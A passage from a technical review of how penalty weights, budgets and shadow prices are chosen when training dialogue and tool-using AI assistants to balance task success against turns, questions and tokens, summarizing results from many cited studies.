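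Rajput and Vogelstein did not train with a fixed penalty. They argue that penalties need a separate coefficient search for every budget, but they also trained a new assistant for every budget. Plotting success against the number of questions takes one run per point with either method. A learned weight is more useful for hitting one particular budget, but the experiment gives no estimate of how many fixed coefficients a designer would have to try to hit it.

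The assistant with a budget of 0.75 doesn't dominate the ones with a budget of 1 either. If we average the two runs at each budget, moving from 0.5 to 0.75 adds about 0.18 to the share of tests passed per extra question, and moving from 0.75 to 1 adds about 0.08, which fits the paper's description of diminishing returns. But if we take only the more successful run at each budget, the figures are 0.13 and 0.22, so returns increase. Two runs per budget are too few to establish whether returns diminish or increase.

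#### An unusually cooperative user

The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, has the full task description and always gives the same answer to the same question. It never loses patience or misunderstands, and it is instructed not to volunteer information, which real users sometimes do.

The same model counts the questions, and it is instructed to count a request to describe the full behavior of one thing as a single question, so the training reward favors broad questions. In one test conversation, the untrained model asks what to do with an empty list, while the trained assistant asks what the task is and gets the whole description. The trained assistant's question is clearly better when the description is missing. But a person would have to type a much longer answer, and the budget doesn't include that effort.

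Every task in the data is also defective in some way, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant has learned to leave clear requests alone.

### Fixed penalties that do as well

Lamb and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison in tool use, testing ten rewards in the same training program. Two use a learned penalty weight for exceeding the budget, and eight use fixed rules. All ten are compared by their success within the same stated budget. The update doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the coefficients don't cancel.

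The learned reward that came first in the previous section had little advantage over the best fixed ones. Its average shortfall was 2.9 points, compared with 3.75 for a plain weighted sum. The weighted sum subtracts a penalty in proportion to the share of the budget used, with 0.5 for the whole budget and a maximum of 1. That is 0.05 per step with a ten-step budget and 0.017 with a 29-step budget. The weighted sum was within two points of the best result at 39.3% of budgets, and the learned reward at 38.8%. The learned reward won outright at only 10.8% of budgets, while a fixed penalty that rises smoothly with the size of the overrun won at 20.1%.

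The form of the penalty seems to matter more than whether its weight is learned. The average shortfall of the eight fixed rewards ranged from 3.3 to 14.0 points, and the learned penalty by itself did worse than six of them. Lamb and colleagues point out that when every attempt in a group exceeds the budget, all of them get the same penalty, so it cancels when they are compared. This can't fully explain the result, because rewarding only success within budget gives no signal at all in such a group, yet it was the best of the fixed rewards.

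One pair of rewards comes close to isolating the effect of learning the penalty weight. The worst fixed reward penalizes the size of an overrun with an untuned coefficient of 0.5. Adding a penalty with a learned weight for any overrun, regardless of size, turns it into the best reward of the ten. No experiment tests the same added penalty with a constant weight, and a constant weight of 0.5 might have done just as well. The learned weight starts at zero and can't exceed 0.5. If half of the larger model's attempts at some budget run over, the weight for that budget reaches 0.5 after about 19 updates, early in a run of 120, and stays there until overruns become rare. The worst fixed reward's three seeds also differed by around ten points, so its shortfall of 14.0 is uncertain.

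A fixed weight can be the safer choice when measurements are noisy. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compares fixed and adaptive weights on numerical problems, including route planning for a rover. Over four random seeds, the fixed weight matched or beat one that rose when few candidates in a batch met the constraints. The paper attributes this to unreliable estimates from early batches of how many candidates complied, which made the adaptive weight respond to noise. These problems are very different from conversations, but the same difficulty applies to any program that estimates average cost from a few rollouts. Rajput and Vogelstein used 32 conversations per batch and suspect that such small batches made their multiplier less stable.

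### A better value or a changing one?

A learned weight may beat a fixed one just because its value is better. A designer could then get the same assistant by trying more fixed weights, so the benefit of learning the weight is that it takes fewer training runs. Or the best weight may change during training, and then no fixed weight would do as well.

The clarification study fits the first explanation better. For the two budgets where the multiplier stayed active, it settled at a positive value. Training with that value fixed from the start might well produce a similar assistant.

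In LEASH, the learned penalty weight λ seems to have helped because it changed during training. In the smaller model's run, λ rose for about 150 steps, then fell, and was close to zero by step 450. The average training answer shrank from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target. A run with λ fixed at its final value would have had almost no penalty, so the final value can't explain the benefit.

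The fall in λ may not have helped much either. Answers within the target carry no penalty, and by the end nearly all training answers in both versions were within it, so even the constant version was penalizing only the occasional long answer. The two versions differed most early in training, when the learned weight was well above 0.1. If the higher early weight produced the gain, a larger constant could have produced most of it too.

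*LEAD* (2026) gives an independent reason to expect the best weight to change during training. Once a model has learned to write compactly, its answers to a problem all have similar lengths, so comparing them by length provides little information, while correctness still varies on hard problems. On this account, a fixed weight either shortens answers before the model has learned to solve the problems or makes too little use of length afterwards. That suggests a light penalty first and a heavier one later, as in the schedule Liu, Cao and colleagues proposed.

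*Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) leads to nearly the opposite order. Its method raises the penalty while accuracy stays at its level before any shortening, and lowers the penalty when accuracy drops. Early answers contain so much repetition that cutting them barely affects accuracy, so the penalty rises early and falls when further cuts begin to reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues' multiplier also rose first and fell later.

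The two orders may suit different starting points. A model that already writes long chains of reasoning has plenty to cut from the first training step, unlike one that is still learning to reason. An assistant that already asks too many questions when training starts would be like the first model, and one that never asks would be like the second. If so, a designer needs to know the starting behavior to choose a schedule, which is an argument for a weight that responds to measurements.

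A few extra runs could distinguish between these explanations. The designer would record the multiplier throughout one training run, then train three new assistants from the same starting model. The first would use a weight fixed at the recorded average, and the second a weight fixed at the recorded peak. The third would follow the recorded values step by step, regardless of its own resource use. If either fixed-weight run matches the original, a better fixed value was enough. If only the third run matches it, the timing of the changes matters, and the designer could reuse the recorded values as a schedule for similar runs. If none of them matches it, the weight has to be adjusted in response to the current run. Each version would need a few seeds, since runs with the same settings can differ by several points.

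## How weights and budgets are chosen

All three methods require the designer to choose a number, either a penalty coefficient or a budget. Designers chose most of the coefficients described so far by convention or to keep the reward terms in proportion. They could choose more deliberately by fitting the coefficient to users' ratings, training at many coefficients and comparing the results, or calculating how much money turns and failures cost. They could also set a budget and learn the weight during training.

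### Fitting weights to users' ratings

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed the first approach in *PARADISE*, a method for evaluating spoken dialogue systems. Developers have people carry out set tasks with the system, log every dialogue and ask the users how satisfied they were. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction from task success and costs:

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ).

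Here κ measures how often the system and the user conveyed details such as the departure city correctly, corrected for chance. If they got 79.5% of the details right and guessing would give 7.9%, κ is (0.795 − 0.079)/(1 − 0.079) = 0.78. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or repairs (utterances that correct a misunderstanding). N subtracts a measure's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The coefficient wᵢ is therefore the drop in predicted satisfaction when a cost rises by one standard deviation and the other measures stay the same.

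In an example with 16 invented dialogues, the coefficients are 0.40 for task success, measured by κ, and 0.78 for repairs. To use them in a reward, a designer has to undo the normalization. The standard deviations in the example are about 0.35 for κ and 12.3 for repairs, so one repair offsets a gain of (0.78/12.3)/(0.40/0.35), or about 0.055, in κ. Without this step, the coefficients can't be carried over to another system, because they depend on how much each measure varied in the original data.

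The formula leaves out the number of utterances because it had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs and so added almost nothing to the prediction. This omission is harmless in an evaluation, but if the formula were used to train a policy, it would not penalize long dialogues that contained no repairs.

A regression also describes only the conversations that people happened to have. If hard tasks lead to long conversations and low ratings, and no other measure captures difficulty, the coefficient on turns will be large even if users don't mind the turns themselves. An assistant trained with that coefficient would cut turns from hard tasks without making the tasks easier. Walker and colleagues warn against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks, and training on the formula produces a different system from the one it was fitted to.

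#### A fitted formula as a training reward

Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used a fitted formula to train ELVIS, a telephone service that read people their email. She fitted it to 219 dialogues with 73 users:

Performance = 0.27·completion + 0.54·recognition − 0.09·interruptions + 0.15·rejections.

Completion is whether users thought they had finished the task, and recognition is how well the system understood them. The last two terms are the rates at which users spoke over the system and at which the system replied that it hadn't understood. The formula explains 39% of the variation in satisfaction. Walker also recorded turns and elapsed time, but neither contributed enough to be included.

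Taken literally, the last term rewards the system for failing to understand the user. Its coefficient is probably positive because rejections already lower the recognition score, and the term offsets part of this. ELVIS could hardly exploit the term, because it chose only how much to let the user lead and how to summarize and read out messages. A language model that writes its own replies would have more opportunity to exploit it.

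Six new users then held 18 dialogues with the trained system. Satisfaction averaged 31.7 out of a maximum of 40, compared with 27.5 in the training dialogues (p = 0.047). But users took an average of 25.8 turns, up from 20.0, and the average call grew from 312 seconds to 369.

Users may have preferred the longer calls. In the training data, system-led dialogues took 339 seconds and scored 28.9 for satisfaction, compared with 296 seconds and 25.0 for dialogues that let the user lead. The system also understood users much better when it led. Being understood seems to have mattered more to them than saving about 40 seconds, although six test users are too few to confirm this. Either way, designers can't use this formula to get shorter conversations.

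Singh, Litman and colleagues avoided weights for a later telephone service by rewarding only task completion (*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, 2002). Walker points out that this wouldn't have worked for ELVIS, since users could complete their tasks whichever strategy it used.

#### Which rating?

The choice of survey question can reverse the sign of the penalty. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) studied about 200 sessions in which people worked with language models on travel plans, data analysis, literature reviews and charts. A judge model scored the finished work, and users answered questions about the session.

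Among sessions of equal quality, satisfaction was the only one of six ratings that reliably fell as the amount of interaction rose (correlation −0.24). Users' confidence in their result rose with interaction (+0.41), so a formula fitted to confidence would reward the assistant for longer conversations.

Quality correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.14 or less. A regression on these ratings might give task success almost no weight, which would be a bad basis for training. The confidence result comes from only 42 students, but it is a good reason to test several questions before fitting a regression. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), developers now use PARADISE much less because newer chatbots are too complex for it.

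### Training at many weights

Ultes and colleagues, whose default reward of 20 points for success and −1 per turn appeared earlier, looked for better weights by experiment. They had six domains: restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and in San Francisco, televisions, and laptops. Training a separate policy at every candidate weight takes many dialogues, so they trained one policy that receives the weights as an input. Their procedure has four steps:

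1. Train the policy on 3,000 simulated dialogues, drawing new random weights for each.
2. Run it for 300 dialogues at each of nine settings, from a weight of 0.1 on success and 0.9 on length to the reverse.
3. Plot success and average turns against the weight, and choose a setting.
4. Train an ordinary policy with the chosen weights.

They averaged the curves over five random seeds. Success rose with its weight and then levelled off. They chose a weight by hand, near the start of the plateau but not right at its edge, in case the curves were slightly wrong.

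The table compares policies trained on 4,000 dialogues with the default and the chosen weights. The second column gives the points for a success when each turn loses one point. Values of 14, 30 and 47 correspond to success weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. (The paper's text and its results disagree on which San Francisco domain got 30 and which got 47. These are the values listed with the results.)

| Domain | Points for success | Penalty per turn, success = 1 | Success, default | Success, chosen | Turns, default | Turns, chosen |
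|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 0.071 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 0.033 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 0.021 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 0.033 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 30 | 0.033 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 47 | 0.021 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

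Success improved in five domains, and in three of those the number of turns barely changed. The choice failed for Cambridge restaurants, where success fell by 2.6 points and the number of turns fell by only 0.1. When Ultes and colleagues later trained separate policies to check their curves, this was the domain where the single policy's curve was misleading. They suggest setting a minimum weight on success to catch such errors.

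The check with separate policies used 9,000 dialogues per domain, 1,000 for each of the nine settings, compared with 3,000 for the single policy. Neither figure includes the test dialogues or the final training. A finer grid would increase the difference.

The new weights shifted the balance towards success, and in several domains they also produced policies that score higher under the default reward, which gives 1 for success and subtracts 0.05 per turn. For laptops, the policy trained with the new weights scores 0.546 − 0.05·8.7 = 0.11 under that reward, compared with 0.07 for the policy trained on it. The new weights also did better in both hotel domains and for televisions, and the two policies practically tied for San Francisco restaurants. Training on the default reward had evidently not found the best policy for that reward, and a larger reward for success made learning easier. A search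 over weights can find this kind of effect, which no calculation of what a turn is worth would reveal.

However, the curves don't determine which point on them is best. Choosing a point near the edge of the plateau means taking nearly all the available success, however many extra turns that takes. For San Francisco restaurants, the new policy gained about 0.055 in success per extra turn. A designer who thinks saving a turn is worth 0.06 in success would keep the old weights.

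Finding good weights also becomes harder with several penalties. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tried seven weights for each penalty when training a simulated agent to reach a goal while meeting requirements such as staying out of lava. One penalty took 7 training runs, two took 49 and three took 343. Two of the 49 runs produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. None of the 343 runs produced an agent that met all three and performed well. A designer with separate penalties for turns, questions and tool calls would face the same growth in training runs.

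A policy that takes the weights as input avoids most of those runs, and the idea also works with language models. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the penalty for asking a question and the penalty for each word of the answer into the assistant's prompt. They varied both penalties during training, and the assistant also adapted to values it had never seen. In this setup, a question is worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than its penalty. They left the problem of where the penalties should come from for future work.

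### Putting a price on turns and failures

A designer can also calculate the coefficient directly, as the cost of a turn divided by the cost of a failure:

w = (value of an hour × hours per turn) / cost of a failure.

Suppose that reading, thinking and typing take the user 40 seconds per turn, that an hour of the user's time is worth $30, and that a failure costs $20. A turn then costs $30 × 40/3,600 = $0.33, and the penalty weight per turn, w, is 0.33/20, or about 0.017. An extra turn is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 1.7 percentage points.

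The $20 has to cover the whole difference in value to the user between a solved task and a failed one. If the user would have gained $12 from a correct solution and loses $8 from a wrong answer, the failure costs $20. Any computing cost belongs in the numerator of w, and one cent per turn would raise w from 0.0167 to 0.0172.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Inputs changed | Cost of a turn | w |
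|---|---|---|
| None | $0.33 | 0.017 |
| 15 seconds per turn | $0.13 | 0.006 |
| 2 minutes per turn | $1.00 | 0.05 |
| $60 an hour | $0.67 | 0.033 |
| Failure costs $5 | $0.33 | 0.067 |
| Failure costs $100 | $0.33 | 0.003 |
| 15 seconds per turn, failure costs $100 | $0.13 | 0.001 |
| 2 minutes per turn, $60 an hour, failure costs $5 | $2.00 | 0.40 |

All of these inputs are plausible. Fifteen seconds, for example, is roughly how long a turn took on ELVIS. Yet the largest coefficient is 320 times the smallest, and the range includes both CToM's tiny penalties and the old dialogue convention of 0.05 per turn.

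The best policy is often the same over a wide range of prices. In the three-policy example, C is best whenever w is below 0.05. At 33 cents a turn, this holds when a failure costs more than $6.67, so the designer doesn't need to know whether a failure costs $20 or $100. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, recommend checking a range of prices when the inputs are uncertain.

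Their own method sets prices for errors and delay from the perspective of the organization deploying the model. The price of an error is the amount of money that would exactly compensate the organization for it. Delay has a price per second, and $1 a minute corresponds to a wage of $60 an hour. They add a third price for declining to answer, which is useful for assistants too, since an honest "I can't do this" usually does less harm than a wrong answer that nobody notices.

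They used these prices to compare reasoning models with cheaper, faster models on difficult math questions. If delay costs nothing, the reasoning models are the better choice once an error costs more than one cent. If delay costs $10 per minute, that threshold rises to $10 per error.

#### Whose costs?

The cost of a failure is the hardest input to estimate. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson calculate it from malpractice payouts. They take an average payout of $500,000 and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error, although they introduce the same estimate as "about $1,000". This figure covers the hospital's losses from lawsuits but not the harm to patients, most of whom never sue. A company that prices its assistant's failures by its own losses could similarly end up with a large w and an assistant that gives up on users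 early.

The time a turn takes the user is easier to measure, but token counts are a poor substitute for it. Imai and colleagues count each token the user writes as 1 and each token the assistant writes as 0.5, because reading is faster than typing. By this measure, two travel-planning sessions with the same top score came to 854 and 60,324. If the longer session was nearly all assistant text, it contained about 120,000 tokens, or very roughly 90,000 words. That would take more than six hours to read, so the user presumably skimmed most of it. Timing the turns would give a better estimate than converting tokens into minutes.

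Imai and colleagues combine quality and the amount of interaction into one score. They divide each by its standard deviation for the task, then subtract interaction from quality. This works for comparing sessions, but it makes one standard deviation of interaction as important as one of quality, however much the user's time is worth. They tested other weights on the assistant's tokens and other measures of interaction, and the rankings stayed similar, with correlations of at least 0.70. They write that they also varied the relative weight of quality and interaction, the choice that matters most for training, but their appendix gives no results for it.

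A carefully calculated penalty weight may also be distorted in training, because group normalization changes its effective size. It is safer to apply the calculated weight after training, to choose between policies. The designer can train policies with several different weights, measure each one's success rate and number of turns, and keep the one with the lowest total loss from failures and time. Ultes and colleagues had no such criterion for their search and had to choose by eye.

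### Setting a budget and reading its price

A budget should come from a limit outside the training program. If users need an answer within three minutes and a turn takes 40 seconds, the budget is 4.5 turns. If an operator can spend $6,000 on 100,000 conversations and a turn costs one cent, the budget is six turns. Liu, Zhao and colleagues likewise say their token budget reflects the delay and computing resources a service can allow.

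Users' patience is harder to turn into a budget. Logs record when users leave, but some leave because they got what they needed. Users lose patience in individual conversations, so a limit on the share of long conversations is more suitable than a limit on average length.

Once training has settled, the multiplier shows what the budget costs in lost success. In symbols,

λ = change in best achievable success / change in budget,

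for a small change in the budget. Economists call this a *shadow price*. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CLAUSE*, state the result for a system that answers questions by exploring a database of linked facts, with separate budgets for steps, tokens and changes to the set of facts it is working with. The multiplier on steps is the accuracy the system would gain if it could take one more step on average.

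In the earlier example with a smooth frontier, success after L turns is 0.90 − 0.01·(8 − L)². With a budget of five turns, success is 0.81 and the multiplier is 0.06 per turn. Raising the budget to 5.1 turns raises success to about 0.816, and this gain of about 0.006 for a tenth of a turn matches the multiplier.

Suppose a turn costs 33 cents. With a multiplier of 0.06, the budget is right only if a failure costs 0.33/0.06, or about $5.60. If a failure really costs $20, the budget is too tight. The penalty per turn should be 0.017, which leads to 7.2 turns and a success rate of 0.89. Failures and time together then cost $4.53 per conversation, compared with $5.47 at five turns. If the budget came from a fixed supply of computing power, more would be worth buying.

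A multiplier of zero means that the budget has no effect, as with the limit of four turns in Rajput and Vogelstein's experiment.

The multiplier can swing up and down, so its average over the last part of training is more informative than its final value. Its units depend on the update rule. LACONIC measures the overrun as a fraction of the budget, so a multiplier of 0.1 with a budget of 2,000 tokens is a penalty of 0.005 per 100 tokens. LACONIC also penalizes only the tokens over budget, so its multiplier is not exactly the shadow price. If the program normalizes success and turn count separately, the multiplier is a rate between their standard deviations instead of a penalty per turn.

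The result of Zhao, Dai and colleagues also assumes that training has found the best policy for the budget, and the experiment by Ultes and colleagues shows that training can fall far short of this. A direct check is to train at two neighboring budgets and compare success. In Rajput and Vogelstein's runs, even the smaller gain in success per extra question, very roughly 0.08, is almost five times the example's penalty of 0.017 per question, so a designer using that penalty should allow more questions.

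### Does a budget only move the arbitrary choice?

Someone still has to choose the budget, and a limit of five turns can be as arbitrary as a coefficient of 0.06. Budgets and coefficients are closely related mathematically. Zellinger and Thomson show that, under suitable conditions, every set of prices corresponds to a set of limits that leads to the same policy, and vice versa.

But a budget is easier to check than a weight. Before training starts, an operator can compare a budget of five turns with a bill, a waiting time or a log of past conversations, but nobody can see what a weight of 0.06 does without a training run. A budget of seven turns also means the same thing in every domain, whereas the same default weights led to quite different lengths in the six domains above. If the budget is a bad one, the designer can notice this from the multiplier.

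These advantages depend on having a real limit to start from. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* says that limits can be hard to choose by intuition, and describes researchers who first had to train without one to learn the normal range of the quantity they wanted to limit. It recommends limiting how often something happens, because a share between 0 and 1 is easy to understand. Choosing to let 5% of conversations run long instead of 10% still requires a judgment about how many frustrated users are acceptable.

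### Comparing the procedures

| Procedure | What the designer supplies | Extra work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting to ratings | A survey and logged conversations | Hundreds of rated conversations | The formula ignores length or rewards it |
| Searching | Candidate weights and a rule for choosing | One run per weight, or one policy that takes weights as input | The curves mislead, or nobody can say which point is best |
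| Pricing | Time per turn, value of time, cost of a failure | Timing turns and estimating losses | The cost of a failure is wrong by a factor of ten |
| Setting a budget | A limit on turns, tokens or long conversations | Repeated runs if actual use misses the limit | The limit has no real basis |

No experiment seems to compare all four on the same assistant. The best evidence for any of them is still the study by Ultes and colleagues, which used simulated callers and small policies that chose from a fixed list of actions.

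For most assistants, pricing is the sensible place to start because it needs no training runs, and even a rough estimate rules out many coefficients. At 33 cents a turn, for example, a coefficient of 0.05 makes sense only if a failure costs as little as $6.60. A few training runs around the calculated value can then show whether training works better at a somewhat different weight, as it did for laptops. An operator with a fixed supply of computing power should set a budget instead and use the price to decide whether that supply is large enough. Ratings are most useful afterwards, to check whether users prefer the assistant chosen this way.

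## Whether the weight should vary by user or task

The formula in the previous section divides the burden of a turn by the harm of a failure, and both vary. Tasks differ in how much work they need and how much harm a failure does. Some users value their time more than others, and the same user may be in a hurry one day and not the next. Not all of these differences call for a different penalty weight.

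### A constant price already allows more work on hard tasks

Suppose a second turn adds 0.30 to success on a simple request and a third adds 0.01, while on a complicated request every turn up to the eighth adds 0.08. With a penalty of 0.05 per turn, the best policy takes two turns on the simple request and eight on the complicated one, even though the weight is the same for both.

An operator with a fixed total number of turns should want the same penalty weight for every task. If the last turn raised the probability of success by 0.08 on one kind of request and 0.03 on another, moving turns from the second kind to the first would solve more tasks. So a difference in how much work tasks need isn't by itself a reason to change the weight.

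One reason to vary the weight is that failure does more harm in some tasks than in others. An assistant that answers trivia questions and also changes flight bookings needs a much higher penalty per turn for the trivia, where failure does less harm. Designers have rarely varied weights for this reason. CollabLLM used different coefficients to keep the penalty below its cap, and Ultes and colleagues used success curves to choose different weights for different domains. Zeng and colleagues used the same effort weight for every task.

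A limit on the number of turns in each conversation has to depend on the task, even if the penalty per turn doesn't. Five turns may be more than enough to reset a password but too few to rebook a family's flights.

### Allowances that grow with the reference solution

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, set such a limit for agents that use tools in 20 simulated services, including banking, calendars and shopping. Each training task comes with a reference solution, a sequence of tool calls that another model produced. If the reference has n calls, the agent may make B calls without a penalty:

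B = n + ⌈β·n⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. They set β to 0.5, so a task with four reference calls has an allowance of six. With their weights, an agent that makes N calls loses

0.075 × max(0, N − B)/B.

| Calls in the reference | Allowance | Penalty per extra call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.005 |

Longer tasks therefore get a larger allowance and a smaller penalty for each call beyond it. The penalty is small compared with the rest of the reward, which totals 1.3 for a perfect attempt. The penalty is meant to offset another term that credits the agent for every reference call it includes, which by itself would encourage the agent to try as many calls as possible.

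They tested the allowance by retraining a 4-billion-parameter model, first without the efficiency term and then with β set to zero. The columns show scores on three tests of tool use, of which only τ²-bench has a simulated user.

| Version | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, β = 0.5 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency term | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| β = 0 | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

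On two of the three tests, the strict allowance (β = 0) did worse than no penalty. This allowance is n, which varies from task to task, although Abdelaziz and colleagues call it a flat budget. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent needs some slack beyond the reference solution. It doesn't test their conclusion that adapting the allowance to the task is essential, because no run gave every task the same allowance.

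The differences may also be partly chance. When the training data was regenerated with a different model, the same agent's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, almost as much as the 6.6 points it lost with β at zero. The paper describes the results of regenerating the data as within noise.

A conversation has no obvious reference length, because the number of turns it needs depends on what the user leaves out of the first message. But if the designer removes the information deliberately, the number of missing details can replace n. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask about images that users wanted it to generate. They hid between 1 and 15 details of each image's description and had the assistant ask one question per hidden detail. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared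 in the assistant's final description.

Training raised that share from 28% to 78% with a simulated user who answered every question, but the assistant never had to decide when to stop asking. When the trained versions could decide, with a limit of twice as many questions as hidden details, they usually asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. A question allowance available only to the training program doesn't teach the assistant to work out from the request how many questions to ask.

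### Lighter penalties on hard questions

Without a reference solution, the training program can estimate difficulty from how often the policy succeeds. DEPO, the method in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, does this for single responses to math problems. It samples eight answers, and each correct answer of length L loses

α·(1 − e^(−α·m))·(L − mean)/std,

where m is the number of correct answers and the mean and standard deviation are those of their lengths. The coefficient in front of the length term therefore grows with the number of correct answers.

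Group normalization changes the effect of this coefficient, as it does for any other. The table shows how much the advantage changes when a correct answer is one standard deviation longer, with α = 0.2. These values are calculated before DEPO's final correction, which keeps the advantages of correct answers positive.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Coefficient | Effect on the advantage | Effect with a constant coefficient of 0.2 |
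|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.110 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.151 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.160 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even a constant coefficient puts about twice as much pressure on problems the policy always solves as on other problems. DEPO's formula widens this gap by weakening the penalty on hard problems, but it has no effect when every answer is correct, because the coefficient cancels.

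On a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO shortened answers by 38% and 36% on two sets of difficult contest problems, and by 45% and 36% on two easier sets. The savings were therefore not clearly concentrated on the easy problems. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy was 2.3 and 2.8 points lower on the difficult sets and 1.0 and 2.4 points higher on the easier ones. The experiments tested removing the whole length penalty but not removing only the difficulty factor, so they don't show whether accuracy on the hard problems would have been worse without that factor.

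A low success rate is a reason to tolerate longer attempts only if the task needs more effort, not if the policy can't do it at all. DEPO limits this problem by adjusting the penalty only on correct answers, so a failed attempt gains nothing by being long. Relaxing the penalty on all conversations about difficult requests could lead to longer conversations that still fail.

### Two users and one average budget

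Suppose Ana and Ben send an assistant the same number of requests. Ana is busy and writes vague requests, and the assistant solves 50% of them in two turns or 90% in eight. Ben has more time and writes detailed requests, and the assistant solves 75% of them in two turns or 90% in eight. The assistant can reach any average in between by mixing two-turn and eight-turn conversations.

| Budget | Ana's turns | Ana's success | Ben's turns | Ben's success | Average success |
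|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five over both users | 8 | 90% | 2 | 75% | 82.5% |
| Average of five for each user | 5 | 70% | 5 | 82.5% | 76.3% |
| Three for Ana, seven for Ben | 3 | 56.7% | 7 | 87.5% | 72.1% |

All three rows average five turns. With a shared budget, training gives Ana the long conversations, because each extra turn raises her success rate by 0.067 and Ben's by only 0.025. This meets the budget exactly, but Ana has the longest conversations even though she has the least time.

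Separate budgets prevent this by giving each user a separate multiplier. When both users have a budget of five turns, Ana's multiplier is 0.067 and Ben's is 0.025, so the same limit penalizes each of her turns 2.7 times as heavily as each of his. The assistant also solves fewer tasks overall, because turns can no longer be shifted to where they help most.

Ana may not be better off with a limit of three turns. Being busy gives her more reason to avoid each turn, but a tight limit helps her only if saving a turn is worth more to her than 0.067 of a solved task. If it is worth less, she would rather answer the questions.

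Lamb and colleagues use their separate multipliers in the same way, for budgets that users state. Write K for the resources a rollout uses and b for its budget. They maximize success subject to

P(K > b) ≤ δ for every b,

where the probability covers only the tasks with budget b, and δ is the share of them that may run over. If Ana asks for at most three turns and Ben for at most seven, Ben's short conversations can't make up for Ana's long ones. To keep a multiplier's influence from depending on how common its budget is, the program divides the multiplier by the budget's share of the training tasks. With six equally common budgets, the penalty for an overrun is therefore six times the multiplier, up to the cap described earlier.

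Each constraint applies to all conversations with the same budget, whoever the user is. If Ana and Ben have the same number of conversations, both ask for five turns, and δ is 10%, up to 20% of Ana's conversations can run over as long as none of Ben's do.

### Telling the assistant its budget

Separate multipliers help little if the assistant can't tell which budget applies, so Lamb and colleagues showed the agent its budget at every turn. They drew a new budget at random for each group of training attempts.

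Stating the budget was not enough by itself. With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained models solved only 37% and 19% of tasks within budget. Agents trained only on task success were given the same information but used about as many steps whatever the budget was. Agents trained with a penalty for overruns generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger and when the task was harder. Three of the penalized 9-billion-parameter agents also made more tool calls per step when the budget was smaller, about 1.9 with a budget of ten steps compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per step at every budget.

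Budgets on tool calls worked less well in this respect. The number of calls rose sharply with task difficulty but changed little with the stated budget.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, give a reason to train with many budgets even if most users will be patient. They compared agents before and after ordinary reinforcement learning with a generous limit on turns. In the same situation, the trained agent chose a better next action than the earlier version only 47% of the time in coding and 43% in a grid game. After a deliberate mistake, those figures were 67% and 66%. Much of what the agent had learned was how to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

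Their remedy, BudgetMix, picks a random limit for each group of attempts, from 10% to 100% of the maximum in steps of 10%. As in Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the prompt states the total and remaining budget. An attempt that doesn't finish within the limit earns no reward, and there is no other penalty for length. All attempts in a group share the same limit, so the program never compares an attempt that was allowed two turns with one that was allowed ten.

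The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on coding tasks of at most ten turns. Each figure is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Training | 25% of the maximum | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
| GRPO, full budget only | 31.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% |
| GRPO, BudgetMix | 45.5% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

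When the agent was allowed a quarter of the maximum turns, ordinary training made it worse than no training, and BudgetMix removed that loss, which was one of its larger gains. Across four kinds of task, two model sizes and three training methods, BudgetMix added an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the maximum and 1.3 points at the full budget, so serving hurried users didn't make results worse for patient ones. But these results measure the chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, which is a poor guide to how reliable a single try is, and a user normally makes only one.

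Zhu and colleagues tested only budgets within the range they had trained on. Lamb and colleagues also tested the agents that use apps outside the training range, and the stronger agents kept their advantage at step and tool-call budgets between and outside the six training values. On a harder set of tasks, the larger agent kept solving more tasks as the step budget rose past 29, the largest it had seen in training. The agents also responded to step budgets on a different test of personal-assistant tasks, without further training.

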